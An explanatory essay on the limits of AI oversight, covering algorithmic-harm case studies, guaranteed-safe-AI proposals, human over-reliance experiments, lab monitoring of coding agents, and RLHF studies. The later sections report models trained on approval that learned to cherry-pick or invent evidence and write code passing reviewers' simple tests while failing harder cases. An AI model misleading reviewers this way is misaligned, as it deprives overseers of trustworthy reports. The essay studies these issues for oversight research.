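Let x be the input, y the result and w the world, meaning everything outside the system that affects the consequences of using the result, such as what people do with it or how a patient's body responds to treatment. The consequences are g(y, w). Their value, compared with not using the result, is v(g(y, w)), so the result is beneficial if this value is above zero.

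Now take two worlds, w₁ and w₂, that would give the system the same training data and the same input. The system runs the same computation in both, so the same account is true in both. But it may be that

v(g(y, w₁)) > 0 and v(g(y, w₂)) < 0

The same account of how an AI reached its results can be correct in two situations when the results are beneficial in only one of them. A reviewer who has only the account must reach the same verdict in both, and will be wrong in one. For instance, records showing that pneumonia patients with asthma did better than other patients would look the same whether asthma itself protected them or their extra care did. The account also doesn't determine how good the consequences are, since two reviewers can expect the same consequences and value them differently.

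This refutes the strong form of the hope about oversight, but not the weak form. A system learns from data about the world, so an account of its reasoning can make some worlds more likely than others. The reviewer's expected value is

E[v | account] = Σ P(w | account) × v(g(y, w))

where P is probability and the sum runs over the possible worlds. An account can improve this estimate without making it certain. It can also tell the reviewer what to investigate. A driver who learns that a route crosses a certain bridge still doesn't know whether the bridge is open, but knows to check.

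For the inference to go through, the reviewer needs three more things:

1. a set W of possible worlds that includes the real one;
2. a way to work out the consequences in each of them, which is g;
3. a standard for judging those consequences, which is v.

The result is beneficial if v(g(y, w)) is above zero for every world w in W. An AI system's reasoning may include a forecast of the consequences, but a correct account of that reasoning shows only that the system made the forecast, not that the forecast is right.

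How much this matters in practice depends on how often reviewers already have the information they need. Three public systems are useful test cases because people knew each one's target or method before it did harm.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to choose the patients. One widely used algorithm predicted each patient's future health care costs from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs. At the hospital researchers studied, patients above the 97th percentile were automatically candidates for the programme, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. For patients above the 55th, the software prompted their doctors to consider enrolling them.

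*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores with signs of illness in patients' medical records. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm was good at its stated task of predicting costs, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that it did so equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally sick white patients. The algorithm correctly predicted this, and the programme treated the lower cost as lower need.

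Someone who traced every step of the computation would have found a sound prediction of costs. To see the problem, they would also have needed to know that access to care was unequal. Knowing that and what the system predicted, they could have worked out the direction of the bias without seeing the computation, but they would have needed health records to measure its size.

The designers had reason to choose cost as the target, since sicker patients tend to cost more. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues also considered it reasonable in some respects. They took their findings to the company that made the algorithm, which found the same bias in its own national data. Together they tried a target that combined health with cost, and it reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. Obermeyer told Scientific American,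 in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that he hoped developers would run basic audits before such products reached patients.

### A formula for exam grades

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of covid-19. Teachers instead estimated the grade each student would have received, and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then adjusted the grades with a formula that it published in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). In simplified form, the share of a school's students who would get a particular grade in a subject was

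P = C + r(q − p)

Here C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years, q is the share predicted for this year's students from their earlier exam results, using national patterns, and p is the same prediction for the school's previous students. The term r is the proportion of students whose earlier results were available. Ofqual assigned the grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them.

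If nobody at a school had received an A*, the top grade, in chemistry in recent years, then C is 0. If this year's students also had the same earlier results as their predecessors, q equals p, so P is 0. No student there could get higher than an A, even the best chemist in the school's history.

Ofqual had told schools in outline how the method worked but held back the precise details until results day. Its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) mentions a film and a factsheet. The outline was enough for critics to object to the method before the results came out. For example, one message in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a file of emails released under freedom of information, warned that it would judge students by their schools' past performance and hurt improving schools.

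On 13 August about 39% of A-level grades, which decide most university places, were lower than teachers had estimated. Classes of five or fewer kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools because they had more small classes. The share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives. Students lost university places and protested, and the government dropped the formula four days after the results came out. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that students eventually received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

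This case favours the weak form. People predicted the harm from a description of the method, and the only other fact they needed was that a weak school can have a brilliant student. They could not have calculated the 39% figure from the formula, because it also depended on how generous the teachers' grades were.

Ofqual understood the formula at least as well as its critics did, but it put more weight on keeping 2020 grades comparable with those of other years. About 25% of A-level grades were A or A* in 2019, compared with about 28% under the formula in 2020 and about 38% under the teachers' grades. Much of the dispute was about whether fairness to individual students justified that grade inflation, which a clearer description of the method would not have settled.

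### A score for donated livers

In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant began offering most livers from one group of donors according to a Transplant Benefit Score. As Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe, one statistical model predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list and another predicts survival after a transplant. The models use 21 facts about the patient, including age, and seven about the donor. Both predictions stop at five years, so

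score = expected survival within five years with a transplant − expected survival within five years without one

The table compares two invented patients, with all figures in years.

| Patient's age | Survival within five years, no transplant | Survival within five years, transplant | Score | Extra life over a whole lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 30 |
| 65 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 10 |

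The older patient would get the liver, although the younger one would gain three times as many years of life.

After the scheme began, older patients received a larger share of the livers. Younger patients had waited longer even before 2018, and agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* reports that the gap kept widening. At the launch, *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced*, a notice from the patients' charity PSC Support, said that the scheme should save and improve more lives. In one respect it did, because fewer people on the waiting list died in the short term. Death rates also became more equal across age groups.

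The problem became prominent only after years of use. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) reported in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that the score could give implausible results, and they argued for more transparency. By then NHS Blood and Transplant had already worked on new estimates for the models, as its methods paper *National Liver Offering Scheme* shows, but better estimates alone do not remove a five-year limit.

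A careful reader of the definition could have noticed that it ignored every year after the fifth and guessed who would lose. But working out how much longer young patients would wait required data on the waiting list and the supply of livers. Allen and colleagues used such data to simulate the scheme on patients whose data had not been used to train the models. A simulation like theirs can show the effect on each age group if someone checks for it.

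Whether the score is unfair is a separate question. Someone who thinks the people most likely to die soon should get priority can defend it, while someone who wants to save as many years of life as possible has good reason to object.

### Rules that go wrong together

In these cases a reader could at least study the whole system. Sometimes the harm comes from several systems acting together, and an account of one leaves out the others.

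In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking about $1.7 million and $2.2 million for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook. He followed the prices and worked out the rules behind them. Each day the first seller set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second then set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. The second seller's price therefore changed each day by a factor of

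0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

so it rose about 27% a day. Ten days later it was about $23.7 million, and soon afterwards somebody corrected it.

Each rule had a plausible purpose. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that the second didn't own the book and charged enough to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in. The harm was trivial because nobody paid these prices, but it would not have been trivial if the two sellers had been the only suppliers of a medicine.

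The first seller could have understood its own rule perfectly and still not have known whether prices would rise or fall. If the second seller had matched the first seller's price, the daily factor would have been 0.9983, and both prices would have drifted down. The rival's rule is part of the world w, which the account of the first rule doesn't describe. Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted the result with one multiplication. With thousands of systems that adapt to each other, prediction would be much harder, even if people understood each system separately.

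People also adapt to AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million test miles safely. If human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the test no longer shows how safe the cars are.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to state the missing premises mathematically and check the system against them. Their approach has three parts:

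- A world model describes how the AI system's output affects the world, including what its designers are unsure about.
- A safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the output meets the specification according to the world model.

Without a world model, people can prove only that a given input leads to a certain kind of output, and not what the output will do. With one, the verifier might show that

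P(g(y, w) breaks the specification) ≤ δ

where δ is a risk that society has agreed to accept. Ideally the public would help to set it.

This kind of guarantee covers the AI system's output, so people need to understand the world model and the specification but not how the system works. Dalrymple and colleagues think the world model and specification may be easier to understand than the system in many fields. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

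The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a model has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of error at each step of a 1,000-step plan, the chance that it makes no errors is only about 37%. The chance that the plan is harmless may be much higher, since an error in the model need not cause harm, but a proof that assumes the model is correct cannot show this.

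#### Can anyone write the world model?

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that a correct account of a process settles its consequences, because a proof is about symbols and applying it to the world requires an accurate description of the world. For example, engineers formally checked the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that certain bugs would not make the software fail, but proved nothing about the landing itself. An analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

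Safety is even harder to verify in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI system could verify whether a DNA sequence is safe to manufacture. Dickson replies that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model can correctly put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value. Similarly, showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell might be enough to show that it cannot infect people. This test would err on the side of caution by also rejecting some useful gene therapies.

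This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, but it works only if the simplified model includes every way harm could occur. Dickson also mentions sequences inserted directly into a cell's DNA with gene-editing tools, and a test for whether a virus can enter a cell would not cover those. To know that the model is conservative enough, the people who build it must already know a lot about what can go wrong.

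Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, objects more broadly in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach moves the problem without solving it, because somebody now has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time directly studying the threats that worry them.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This helps because critics can object early, as they could with the exam formula before it produced any grades. But the five-year limit on liver survival was also explicit, and the scheme still ran for years before the problem became prominent.

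Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That seems right, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form people can't read. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. A wide range makes the guarantee more trustworthy, but it may also rule out most useful plans.

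#### Can anyone write the specification?

If the American health care algorithm's specification had been to predict costs accurately for both groups, a verifier could have produced a valid proof that it met the wrong goal. An AI system that searches hard for ways to satisfy a specification makes this problem worse, because it may find some that don't achieve the real goal.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do with it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes, which is the problem Christiano and colleagues posed with the guarded vault.

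The co-author accepts part of this objection, replying that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. The co-author considers it better suited to fields that scientists understand well, such as running an electrical grid, where designers can specify which states the system must avoid without defining everything people value. This limit is reasonable, but it excludes much of what people now ask AI systems to do.

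#### Can the verifier do its job?

Hatfield-Dodds also says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for today's verification tools. This is a serious problem for proving something about the whole model, but less so for checking a particular output, such as a program or a schedule. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

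A system could still hide a harmful effect in a plan that satisfies the specification. The co-author's reply suggests also requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct one. The system could then only give that plan or refuse to answer, so it could barely influence the world through its choice of plan. But practical problems usually have many acceptable solutions. For those, the reply suggests limiting how much information the system can convey through its choice, which gives weaker protection.

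Critics also expect useful proofs to cover only short periods. Designers can partly get around this by pairing an advanced controller with a simple, cautious one. The verifier then only has to show, a few steps ahead, that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety, rather than prove that the advanced controller will be safe forever. If it can't show this, it switches control to the cautious controller. This could work for a power grid that can return to a normal state, but it would not help with an irreversible action, such as releasing an organism.

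### What happened when Britain funded the idea

Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in 2024 at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Its goals were to use advanced AI under mathematical guarantees in fields where safety matters, and to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

In November 2025 the programme changed course because general AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, as he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He had planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the work, but now thought that ordinary progress would soon give general models many of the same abilities. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million to tools for writing and checking mathematical models.

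By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, and narrower goals. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, in the hope that AI can make verified software much cheaper to produce. It is due to end in 2027.

This progress is mainly on the verifier. Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people will have to examine both carefully. For scientific subjects such as epidemics and the economy, she says the programme may need to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct. A consistent model has no contradictions, but it can still be wrong about what a policy will do.

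### When the account comes close to settling it

Understanding the process comes much closer to settling the consequences in a closed setting, where a result has few effects and people agree on what counts as success. Suppose a program sorts a list of names by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. Someone who understands the method can prove that it will sort any list correctly. If the sorted list is used only to print a directory, little could make a correct result harmful. In the terms of the argument, the result has the same value in nearly every world in W.

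A more impressive example is the operating system core seL4, whose code has been mathematically proven to meet its specification. An American military research programme used seL4 and other verified parts in real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann reports that these parts withstood sustained attempts to break into them.

Even here, the proof depends on the hardware behaving as assumed. Dalrymple and colleagues mention attackers who have broken into verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. The proof also covers only what the software does, so it can help to show that an intruder won't take over the helicopter, but not that the crew's mission will do good.

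Understanding how an AI reached a result is most useful when people have already limited what the result can affect and agreed on what it should achieve. Many engineering tasks come close to meeting these conditions. A hospital's admissions policy or a country's exam grades are much further from meeting them, because they affect many people who want different things.

### Forecasting with and without the account

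The three public cases can't show how much an account of the process usually helps, because people chose to study them after something had gone wrong. People can easily find a warning in a method once they know the harm. In a fairer test, people would forecast the consequences before anyone could see them.

Researchers could take 200 decisions that organisations were about to make with readable models, so that nobody would doubt the accounts. For each decision, they would publish in advance what they would measure, for which groups and by what date. People affected by the decisions would say beforehand which outcomes they would count as harmful. The researchers would then assign forecasters at random to four groups:

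| Group | Account of how the model works | Facts about where it will be used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes |

Everyone would see the result and its intended use. The facts about the setting might include how a hospital treats asthmatics or how much it spends on different patients. Each forecaster would give the probability that the decision would cause one of the listed harms. The researchers would score the forecasts by

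average error = (1/N) Σ (forecast − outcome)²

where N is the number of decisions and the outcome is 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it didn't. If harm followed 20% of the decisions, someone who always said 20% would score 0.16, and a perfect forecaster would score 0.

The strong form predicts that the second group would score close to 0. The weak form predicts only that the second group would do better than the first, or the fourth better than the third. The public cases suggest that the account would help most in the fourth group, where people could combine it with what they knew about the setting. If the fourth group did no better than the third, the account would have added nothing to ordinary knowledge.

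Organisations would have to carry out all 200 decisions, or a random selection of them, whatever the forecasters said. If they dropped the ones that looked dangerous, nobody would find out whether the forecasters' warnings were right. The researchers would therefore have to choose decisions whose possible harms were small or reversible, so the results might not apply to plans too dangerous to try.

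## How reviewers miss errors in reasoning they can read

The weak form of the hope about oversight is that people judge results better when they can see how a system reached them. This only works if they notice errors in what they see. Researchers have tested this by giving people faulty results, with and without an account of the process, and counting how many accept them. They call it over-reliance when someone accepts a wrong result they could have rejected.

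### Three bathrooms and one bedroom

The earlier experiments used systems much simpler than a language model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four of them with 3,800 members of the public. Each person estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a model that calculated a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some people saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predictions. Everyone priced the same apartments, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

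In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. The researchers had invented the last one, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predicted price was too high. People who could see the model's weights had the information they needed to spot this error. Yet they stayed closer to the model's prediction than people who couldn't see the weights, so their estimates were worse.

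A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result. The evidence was more mixed for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the model's weights made larger errors in estimating the selling price, but there was no reliable evidence that they followed the model more closely. People without a model did better on this apartment than any group that had one.

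People who saw the weights of the two-fact model understood it better in one sense, because they were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions followed theirs, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The most likely explanation is that people may have been too busy with the list of weights to notice that the apartment was odd. To test this, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some people a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. In another experiment, people priced every apartment before they knew there would be a model. Those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than people who saw them in the first two experiments.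 This comparison is weaker evidence, because the researchers had also changed other things, including the order of the apartments.

The weights were a true and complete account of the model, so unfaithfulness can't explain the result. The result counts against the weak form, at least for people without special expertise who have to find one strange case among many ordinary ones.

### Doctors and a biased model

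In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest x-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

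The clinicians then judged six cases with predictions from an AI model. Three cases used an ordinary model, and three used one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the x-ray image. The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them.

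So the explanations recovered about 2.3 of the points of accuracy that clinicians had lost with the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Explanations may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations shown to clinicians highlighted the biased models' focus on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Any of these clinicians would have known that weak bones are not a sign of pneumonia. The doctors in the 1990s project had an easier job, because the program wrote its asthma rule in words and the team asked them about it directly. When an explanation is a highlighted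 patch on an x-ray, the viewer has to work out what the model detected there and how it affected the prediction.

Some studies have found explanations helpful. In one of them, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the diagnostic advice was correct. When advice is always right, anything that makes people follow it more often will improve their accuracy, including a bad explanation that sounds good. A study like this can't show whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

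A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was too small to distinguish from chance. In another of the eight, one kind of explanation did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the 118 participants were not experts, and people can be satisfied with an explanation that has misled them.

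### Errors planted in a chain of thought

The apartment model and the diagnostic models gave no written reasoning for their conclusions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice errors in a chain of thought. They chose 400 everyday moral situations, each with a picture and a short description, from a collection that labels each one acceptable or unacceptable. OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote step-by-step reasoning leading to a verdict. Another model and two people checked that this reasoning was sound, and the researchers then planted errors in some of it.

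Suppose, to use an invented example, that a picture shows a man carrying a bicycle out of a garage. The sound reasoning might run as follows:

1. A man is carrying a bicycle out of a garage.
2. The description says that the bicycle belongs to his neighbour.
3. Nothing suggests that the neighbour agreed.
4. He is taking it without permission, which is wrong.

The researchers planted omissions by removing a sentence the verdict depended on, such as the third, and editing the text to hide the gap. They planted contradictions by rewriting a sentence to deny its main claim, so the reasoning might call the bicycle the man's own and still conclude that he was stealing it. They planted hallucinations by adding a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description, such as bolt cutters in the man's hand. Two people checked a sample and found the intended error in 95.8% of cases.

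Park and colleagues recruited 800 people online and showed each person one situation with a piece of reasoning and a verdict. Half of the verdicts matched the collection's label. Each person said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how far they would trust the system with similar cases. The table gives the share of people who reported an error.

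| Planted error | All verdicts | Verdict matched the label | Verdict did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

When reasoning had a missing step, 39.4% of the people who read it reported an error. Probably fewer noticed the missing step, since 15.5% of people reported errors in sound reasoning. If people who noticed nothing reported errors at that same rate, about 28% noticed the missing step, because (0.394 − 0.155) / (1 − 0.155) ≈ 0.28.

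People who missed a planted error agreed with the reasoning and trusted it almost as much as people who read reasoning with no planted error. Their average agreement was 4.08 and their average trust 3.12, compared with 4.21 and 3.23 when there was no planted error. People who caught the error averaged 3.30 and 1.99. In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, the person missed it and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more. That happened about half as often with contradictions and hallucinations.

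The study probably made errors easier to catch than they are in ordinary use, because it asked people outright whether there was one. But the readers were members of the public who each judged a single case, and moral questions lack clear right answers like those in arithmetic. Some readers may also have thought a missing step was too obvious to state, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. The exact rates may not carry over to specialists checking a medical or engineering plan, but their order probably will, because the reason omissions are hard to see has little to do with morality.

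### Missing steps, agreement and tone

Readers can catch a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and a hallucination by looking for the detail in the picture. To notice an omission, they must already have their own idea of what the reasoning should contain. The pneumonia model had the same kind of gap. Nothing in its 56 graphs showed that treatment was missing from the facts it used. Omissions are the errors people catch least often, and Park and colleagues also found them to be the most common error in reasoning that six AI models wrote without any planted faults.

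Reasoning that starts from a false premise can also be hard to fault, because every later step may follow correctly. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports this effect in AI models that judge other models' answers. On one set of factual questions, 23.2% of the answers were correct, but a small model called Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of them without the reasoning and more after reading it. People might be harder to mislead than a small model, but they face the same problem if they check only whether each step follows from the last.

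People also agreed with the verdict more and reported fewer errors of every kind when it matched the label. Park and colleagues describe this as a link between agreement and reduced scrutiny, but their figures allow another reading. When the verdict didn't match, people also reported far more errors in sound reasoning (27% compared with 4%). The gap in reported errors between flawed and sound reasoning was 51 points for contradictions when the verdict matched and 55 when it didn't. For omissions, it was 27 points and 21. So people distinguished flawed reasoning from sound reasoning about equally well in both conditions, but were more ready to say that something was wrong when the verdict didn't match.

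Park and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that agreement makes people less attentive. Why a flaw goes unreported may not matter much for oversight, because it goes through either way. The danger is greatest when the reviewer and the AI system share a mistake. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, describe a doctor who follows flawed treatment advice because the explanation fits what the doctor already believes, even though it doesn't match how the model works. They warn that such explanations can combine with automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, and give people an illusion of understanding.

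The evidence on tone is firmer, because Park and colleagues assigned tone at random. Some readers saw confident wording such as "definitely" and "obvious", others saw tentative wording such as "might" and "perhaps", and a third group saw something in between. Across sound and flawed reasoning together, 50.4% of people reported an error when the wording was tentative and 40.5% when it was confident. Some of that drop could be fewer false alarms about sound reasoning, but the drop was largest for reasoning with an omission. Confident wording didn't make people agree with the verdict or trust the system more.

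In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of the 22 people interviewed worried about AI systems that are wrong but sound certain. One surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistake usually comes with signs, such as a missed examination or a hesitant voice. An AI system may give a wrong answer without these signs, and a junior doctor may not feel able to question it.

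### When the agent explains its own work

Software developers now often review an AI agent's code together with the agent's explanation of what the code does. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), from the University of Oxford, the research organisation SaferAI and elsewhere, think this weakens the review. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, they applied methods from aviation and nuclear safety to an imaginary AI company whose agents write its code. One method looks for ways that ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a serious failure even when no single part has broken.

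Carlucci and colleagues are concerned about anchoring, which happens when the first thing people see pulls their later judgement towards it. Suppose an agent writes that its change makes failed downloads restart automatically. The reviewer looks for code that restarts downloads, finds it and approves the change. The change might also switch off a security check, which the reviewer could miss because they were confirming the agent's description instead of checking what else the code did. Carlucci and colleagues stress that the problem isn't haste, because a careful reviewer would still start from the agent's description.

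They built this analysis from public documents and haven't measured how strong the effect is in any company, but the apartment experiments offer some support. People who saw the model's predictions for the two unusual apartments gave higher prices than people with no model, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the predictions anchored them. If the same remedy works for code review, reviewers should read the code and write down what it does before they see the agent's explanation. That would take longer, and none of these studies tested it with code.

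Carlucci and colleagues point out that agents write tests and documentation as well as explanations, and that later agents copy this material and later reviewers use it to decide what is normal. An agent that consistently overlooks some kind of fault will probably write tests that miss it too.

Even the best way of reading takes time, and AI systems can produce work much faster than people can check it. Suppose a reviewer has 30 hours a week to check 60 changes, which is half an hour for each. If agents triple the number of changes, each gets ten minutes. In one experiment, computing students had ten minutes to judge a short program and could run it, but their judgments were still wrong about 31.3% of the time.

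Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI uses an AI model to monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of around 30 minutes, so a warning can arrive after a reviewer has already approved the change. At Anthropic, a layered system filters the agents' activity, and people review roughly thirty summaries a week.

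Companies can respond to the extra work in ways that each seem sensible. They might delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, grant exceptions to save time, and keep the same review requirements as the number of changes grows. Carlucci and colleagues worry that these choices all result from the same pressures and weaken every safeguard at once. A company that counts on monitoring to catch what its reviewers miss could find that both have become less reliable for the same reason.

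### Training on approval

So far the errors have been accidents or plants. Training can make errors harder to find without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to write answers that should score well. If reviewers approve or reject each answer, the share they approve is

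P(approve) = P(right) × P(approve | right) + P(wrong) × P(approve | wrong)

Training a model on reviewers' approval rewards it equally for being right more often and for making its wrong answers more convincing, because both raise the share of its answers that reviewers approve. Suppose half of its answers are right, and reviewers approve 80% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones, or 62.5% overall. If they came to approve 70% of the wrong answers, the total would rise to 75% with no improvement in accuracy. At the original approval rates, the model would have to be right about 86% of the time to reach 75%.

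*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect in two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The 31.3% error rate mentioned earlier is from these students.

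That was before the model was trained on approval. Afterwards, the students were wrong 45.7% of the time. The share of programs they approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share that were correct barely rose. In the story task, the researchers tried two kinds of reward. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other.

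Training had led the models to exploit weaknesses in how people check. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues had rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. The trained model wrote programs that passed the students' tests but failed on harder cases. Its code was also less readable and had fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. In the story task, the model learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence.

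### What a second look at the experiment found

This result now looks weaker as evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that it cut the stories off after a short opening. In about 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text wasn't enough to determine the answer. The model that gave the rewards never saw the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check it. Training under these conditions could teach a model to be persuasive but not to be right.

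Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with a newer model, the full story and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards by giving worse answers. They also tried the newer model with the stories cut short again and hidden from the model that gave the rewards. Accuracy then barely rose above guessing, which suggests that access to the story accounted for most of the improvement. The original team's first author told them that the human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in checking the arguments.

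Their re-examination also has limits. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the part with human reviewers. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't retrain the model with that fault fixed. They also accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products that learned from user feedback.

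The findings about the reviewers are more reliable than the findings about training, because real people read the answers and approved many more of the wrong ones, whether or not the training code had a fault. So people with only a few minutes to check an answer can approve a wrong one if it is persuasive. It is still unclear how often normal training produces such answers. Rewarding written reasoning for satisfying a reader would create the same incentive to make it persuasive, which is one reason OpenAI advises keeping it away from automated graders.

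### Ten thousand results

A reviewer who misses some errors may still be very useful. In a made-up example, reviewers check 10,000 results, of which 1% are harmful. They catch 70% of the harmful results and wrongly flag 5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Good | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 565 | 9,435 | 10,000 |

The reviewers made the right decision about 94.75% of the results. That sounds impressive until one notices that approving everything would have been right 99% of the time. A better measure is the chance that an approved result is harmful, which is

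h(1 − c) / [h(1 − c) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

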